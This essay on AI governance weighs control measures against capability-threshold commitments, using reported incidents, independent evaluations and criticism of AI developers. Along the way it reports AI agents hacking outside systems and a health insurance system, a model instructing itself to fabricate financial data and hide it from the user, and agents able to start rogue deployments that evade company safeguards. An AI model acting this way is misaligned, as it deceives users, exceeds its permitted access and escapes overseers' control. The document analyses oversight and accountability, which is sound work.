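There are few cases, and companies found several of them only because they went looking. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, pointed out that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Other companies then reported more incidents. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the environment, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website (2026). OpenAI also admitted that its agents had targeted American government websites and broken into Australia's public health insurance system. A developer that has reported nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have done a search as extensive as the review of 141,006 transcripts.

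On 16 September, OpenAI began a system for regularly disclosing misalignment, starting with six reports from training or evaluation. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes OpenAI's warning that the reports describe individual cases and do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

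Most of the facts also come from the companies involved. The main exception is METR and Redwood's investigation, which OpenAI limited to the agents' behaviour in connection with the Hugging Face attack. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the warning signs in May, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the company's planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they could not check the claim that better monitoring would have given a day's warning. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

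That criticism of the terms is fair, but the investigation still produced evidence that OpenAI could not easily have supplied on its own authority, especially about the agents' motives. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would need to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, far longer than the six days its investigators spent at OpenAI.

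## Whether control complements or replaces capability commitments

If finding the cause of an incident takes months, a developer has to decide whether to stop using its models until it knows what went wrong, or repair its controls and carry on. A developer that carries on will probably argue that its controls make this safe enough. Whether that argument is good depends on what the developer thinks control is for, and there are at least three answers.

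### Three claims about control

Control might be one of the safeguards that a capability threshold requires. The developer would then keep its usual commitment to wait until the safeguards are ready. Redwood Research argued for control partly on these grounds. In early 2024 it accepted that capability tests were the easiest way to show that models were safe, but pointed out that the tests didn't settle what a developer would do once its models began to look dangerous.

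A bolder claim is that control lets a developer keep working past a threshold where it would otherwise have to halt. Continuing doesn't necessarily break an if-then commitment, because the Carnegie Endowment's version only requires a delay until the safeguards are in place, and adequate controls would end that delay. The dispute is then about who decides whether the controls are adequate, and by what standard.

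Control may also be worth having when a developer won't halt at all. This is the easiest claim to defend, because the controls only have to be better than no controls.

Suppose that using a model inside a company carries a 10% chance of catastrophe without controls and a 4% chance with them, and that the company has promised to accept no more than 1%. If the company is determined to use the model anyway, it should certainly have the controls, because they remove more than half of the risk. But they don't entitle it to use the model, because the remaining risk is still above its limit. A company can easily treat evidence that its controls reduce risk as if it showed that they reduce it enough.

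Redwood suggests that companies commit to high-quality control evaluations, perhaps run by an outside evaluator, and to reaching a sufficient level of safety on them, without asking companies to drop their existing commitments. It also hopes that developers will avoid building uncontrollable models for as long as possible. This limit would in effect be a capability threshold, and Redwood thinks it would be somewhat clearer than some other standards because control is comparatively easy to evaluate.

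### Four cases

A perfectly aligned model could still help someone make a biological weapon. It would refuse an open request, but it can't always tell why someone is asking about laboratory technique. A control evaluation is of little use here, since it measures what the model could do if it were hostile. Developers can use a capability threshold to determine when the model's help becomes dangerous enough to need filters and checks on who gets access.

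The threshold doesn't ensure that anyone switches the filters on everywhere. Anthropic had recognised the danger and chosen the right safeguard, but The Next Web reported that the gap in its contractors' filters lasted from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists by ai.rud.is, Anthropic gave its past risk from known chemical and biological weapons a worse rating after disclosing the gap.

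Stolen weights are a harder problem for both approaches, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Control can help prevent theft where the barriers that obstruct an escaping model also obstruct a human thief. A capability threshold can help more if it requires the developer to meet a security standard before training the model.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, claims that the highest of RAND's five security levels isn't currently possible. If he is right, a developer that expects a leading state to steal its model has no adequate safeguard, and its only option is not to train the model.

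Control helps a company most when its model is misaligned but falls below every misuse threshold. Quill, the hypothetical coding model that writes half of its company's training and monitoring code, falls below them all. If it were misaligned, the company would depend on code review, narrow permissions and monitoring to limit the damage.

Real companies may already have been close to this position in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the agents they used internally. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission), whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly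 robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 to be below its research threshold a few weeks earlier.

Control may not be enough, because reviewers might never notice if a model slowly distorted safety research. Good evidence that the model was aligned would help, but developers can't yet produce it reliably.

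The last case is a model more capable than the systems monitoring it. Redwood accepts that control eventually fails here and expects developers to need other methods by then, most obviously alignment techniques that keep models from scheming.

Until such methods exist, the developer would have to stop before it built such a model. None of the three companies' current frameworks sets a threshold at that point. Google's old Level 2, which covered models that might be dangerous even with monitoring, came closest, but Google removed it. This kind of threshold would be hard to apply, because the developer would have to notice that its monitors were falling behind while they still worked well enough to show it.

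Halting development wouldn't make the next model safe either. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and resigned from the company in 2026, wrote in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that before anybody creates significantly more capable systems, "we need new science" to ensure that models make safe choices when people aren't looking. He thinks nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, and that more money or effort wouldn't fix it. A halt and control would both give researchers time to develop that science, but neither would produce it.

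### The case for letting control take over

Developers have found thresholds very hard to apply. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so they can no longer show how close its models are to the threshold. Control evaluations have the narrower aim of testing whether a particular set of safeguards would stop a particular model. Redwood thinks people would probably find it easier to agree on standards of evidence for control than for other approaches to safety.

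Thresholds also give a developer a reason not to examine its models too closely. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company that applied strict controls to all its models would have much less to gain by calling one of them weak.

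But control also depends on vague thresholds. The developer has to decide which models are too weak to scheme, which it does using capability tests, and how small a chance of failure is acceptable. Control also creates a similar bad incentive, because a company that can continue only if it passes a control evaluation has a reason to hire an unimaginative red team. An outside red team would reduce that problem, but outside testers would help just as much with capability thresholds.

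The argument from competition, which persuaded Anthropic, is a better reason to prefer control. A promise to stop hurts a company most when its rivals are close behind, which is also when the company is most likely to break it. Monitoring requires giving up some computing power and speed. In a reply to one of Anthropic's critics, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. On that view, control lets a careful company stay at the frontier, where it has more influence.

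Williams and Freund are sympathetic to the change of policy, though they disliked it at first. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause about reckless rivals, or dropped it and honestly explained why. They prefer the last option. Using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little to the world's risk even when they added a lot.

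Williams and Freund also give the best reply to the argument from competition, which is that a promise can do some good even if the company might break it. Anthropic's promise meant that deploying a model without adequate safeguards would hurt its reputation more. An actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led others to act. Williams and Freund don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable and goes ahead anyway. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the change worried them less than it worried others. Anthropic's later decision to postpone pre-training suggests that they were a little too pessimistic.

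Anthropic mostly added reporting, in the form of Risk Reports and a roadmap of goals, and did not replace its old promise with control either. To make that substitution, a developer would have to promise a result, for instance that it won't use a model internally unless an outside red team has failed to defeat the safeguards.

Competition can erode safeguards as well as promises to stop. Amodei says that Anthropic's biological filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own more permissive models. Managers who want quick results could similarly push to loosen code review and limits on agents' access. However, under its policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. A clause like this might lead developers to copy each other's cheap controls, but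 it wouldn't lead them to copy an expensive pause.

A developer can also benefit from control without anyone else's cooperation. In the earlier example of three developers, the total yearly risk rose from 3% to 3.2% when one of them paused. If that developer had kept working and used control to cut its own risk from 1% to 0.4%, its rivals would have had no new reason to race, and the total would have fallen to about 2.4%. Redwood adds that developers can begin work on control now, without a scientific breakthrough.

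The weakness of control is that a developer can apply it only to its own models. Of the remaining 2.4%, two percentage points come from the rivals. Control is therefore a good policy for a company acting alone, but no reason to abandon agreements that would bind all three. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of these companies, including senior executives, had asked the American government to help build the tools for pacing AI development. Karnofsky, who wrote about if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, thinks "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic should therefore push harder for it, since by Anthropic's own reasoning nothing else would solve the problem.

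### The case against

Control does little to stop people from using a model to help build weapons or from stealing its weights, and Redwood offers it only as a defence against models that deliberately undermine safety measures. A developer could keep its capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks but replace those for misalignment with control. This is the most defensible form of substitution, because a capability test can't show what a model's aims are.

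Control still doesn't address models that become too capable for their monitors. Redwood hopes that controllable models will have done enough safety research by then, and that political pressure can delay the first uncontrollable model, ideally by at least a few years. Redwood's plan therefore needs a developer that is willing to slow down as its models approach that point. If the developer has given up every threshold for misalignment by then, its policy won't specify when to slow down.

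Control may also become a reason to scale up. If a company's controls halve the risk of each task, and it responds by giving its agents three times as much sensitive work, its total risk rises by half. This can happen without bad faith, because managers who see that the agents are safer may reasonably decide to use them more.

The best reply is that developers were scaling up long before they had such controls, and that control sometimes leads them to stop. OpenAI paused in September 2026 after an alert from its monitoring, though no capability threshold required it to. Critics can cite the same episode, because the pause lasted less than two weeks for all but one model.

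Some critics think that no safeguard now available justifies the pace. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, in his view, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. Controls can reinforce that belief, since staff can take each new one as further evidence that the right company is ahead.

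### The statement of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that AI systems able to improve themselves could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also say Anthropic has quietly weakened its safety pledges and is "not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories at launch, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, put the number above 1,000 six days later.

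The Center's separate, more specific announcement charged that Anthropic promotes self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

The statement doesn't mention control, and its signatories disagree about how fast AI should go. Leaders of PauseAI signed it, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The signatories do agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation for safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, signed it and objects to the pace. He said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public and are "pedal to the metal" on self-improving AI in private. Neither better monitoring nor a threshold that left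 Anthropic free to continue would answer that objection.

Anthropic did not immediately comment to The National, but Amodei had already answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies' conduct on safety. Amodei listed measures that had cost the company money, including its biological filters and its decision to wait from February, when it first had Mythos-class models, until June to make them generally available. He thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

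Those costs are real, but they mostly concern what customers can do with the models. Calvin had also criticised how much computing power Anthropic uses internally to speed up AI research, which Amodei regarded as ordinary business that predated his call to slow frontier AI development. A company can be careful about releases and still move very fast internally. Postponing pre-training answers this criticism better, although the delay lasts only about two months.

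### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can check claims about capability thresholds more easily than claims about control. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat the tests, try harder to bring out its abilities and publish a different result. But they can't learn from the model whether the company monitors every workload, who can extend an agent's permissions or how quickly staff respond to an alert. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

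The advantage is smaller for models that a company uses only internally, and it doesn't apply to promises to halt. The table compares an outsider, who has only the released model and the company's published documents, with an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

| Question | Outsider with the released model and published documents | Embedded evaluator |
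|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a dangerous ability? | Can test it, but only after release and with the product's safeguards on | Could test earlier and internal versions, and see how much effort the company put into elicitation |
| Are the promised safeguards running? | Can examine the product's filters but not internal monitoring | Could check records of what the company monitored and who responded to alerts |
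| Did the developer halt when it said it would? | Can see only that no new model has come out | Could speak to staff and look at what is still running |
| Would the safeguards stop a hostile model? | Can judge the company's written argument | Could help plan the attacks in a control evaluation, or judge whether the company's red team was good enough |

Until recently, reviewers had a level of access somewhere in between. For its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) received the full text, an unredacted draft of an internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Such evidence can show whether a company's argument is honest and reasonable, but it is much less likely to uncover a problem the company has missed. For example, a reviewer reading about Anthropic's biological filters in 2025 would have had no reason to suspect that they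 weren't running on contractors' exchanges, but someone who could search the logs might have found out.

The companies in METR's 2026 pilot provided more, letting METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and sharing non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR also drew on a separate exercise in which a red team worked inside Anthropic. The pilot assessed whole companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically. This approach suits control better than a review at each release, because a company can change its agents' access at any time.

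The companies had no right to approve the final report, but METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. To keep good relations with the companies, it avoided comparing them and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A commenter on METR's post wrote that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation.

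Withholding information from embedded evaluators should be harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute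 without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs permission to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

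The companies also choose their evaluators, and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. This tie is much weaker than a joint business, but METR needs the access to do this work, and a company can withdraw it.

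An embedded evaluator could publish a finding that a company's controls had failed or that it had ignored a threshold, but couldn't stop the company. According to The Decoder, Amodei proposed a stronger arrangement in June, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. For loss of control at least, the testers would have to examine the company's permissions, monitoring and staff as well as its model.
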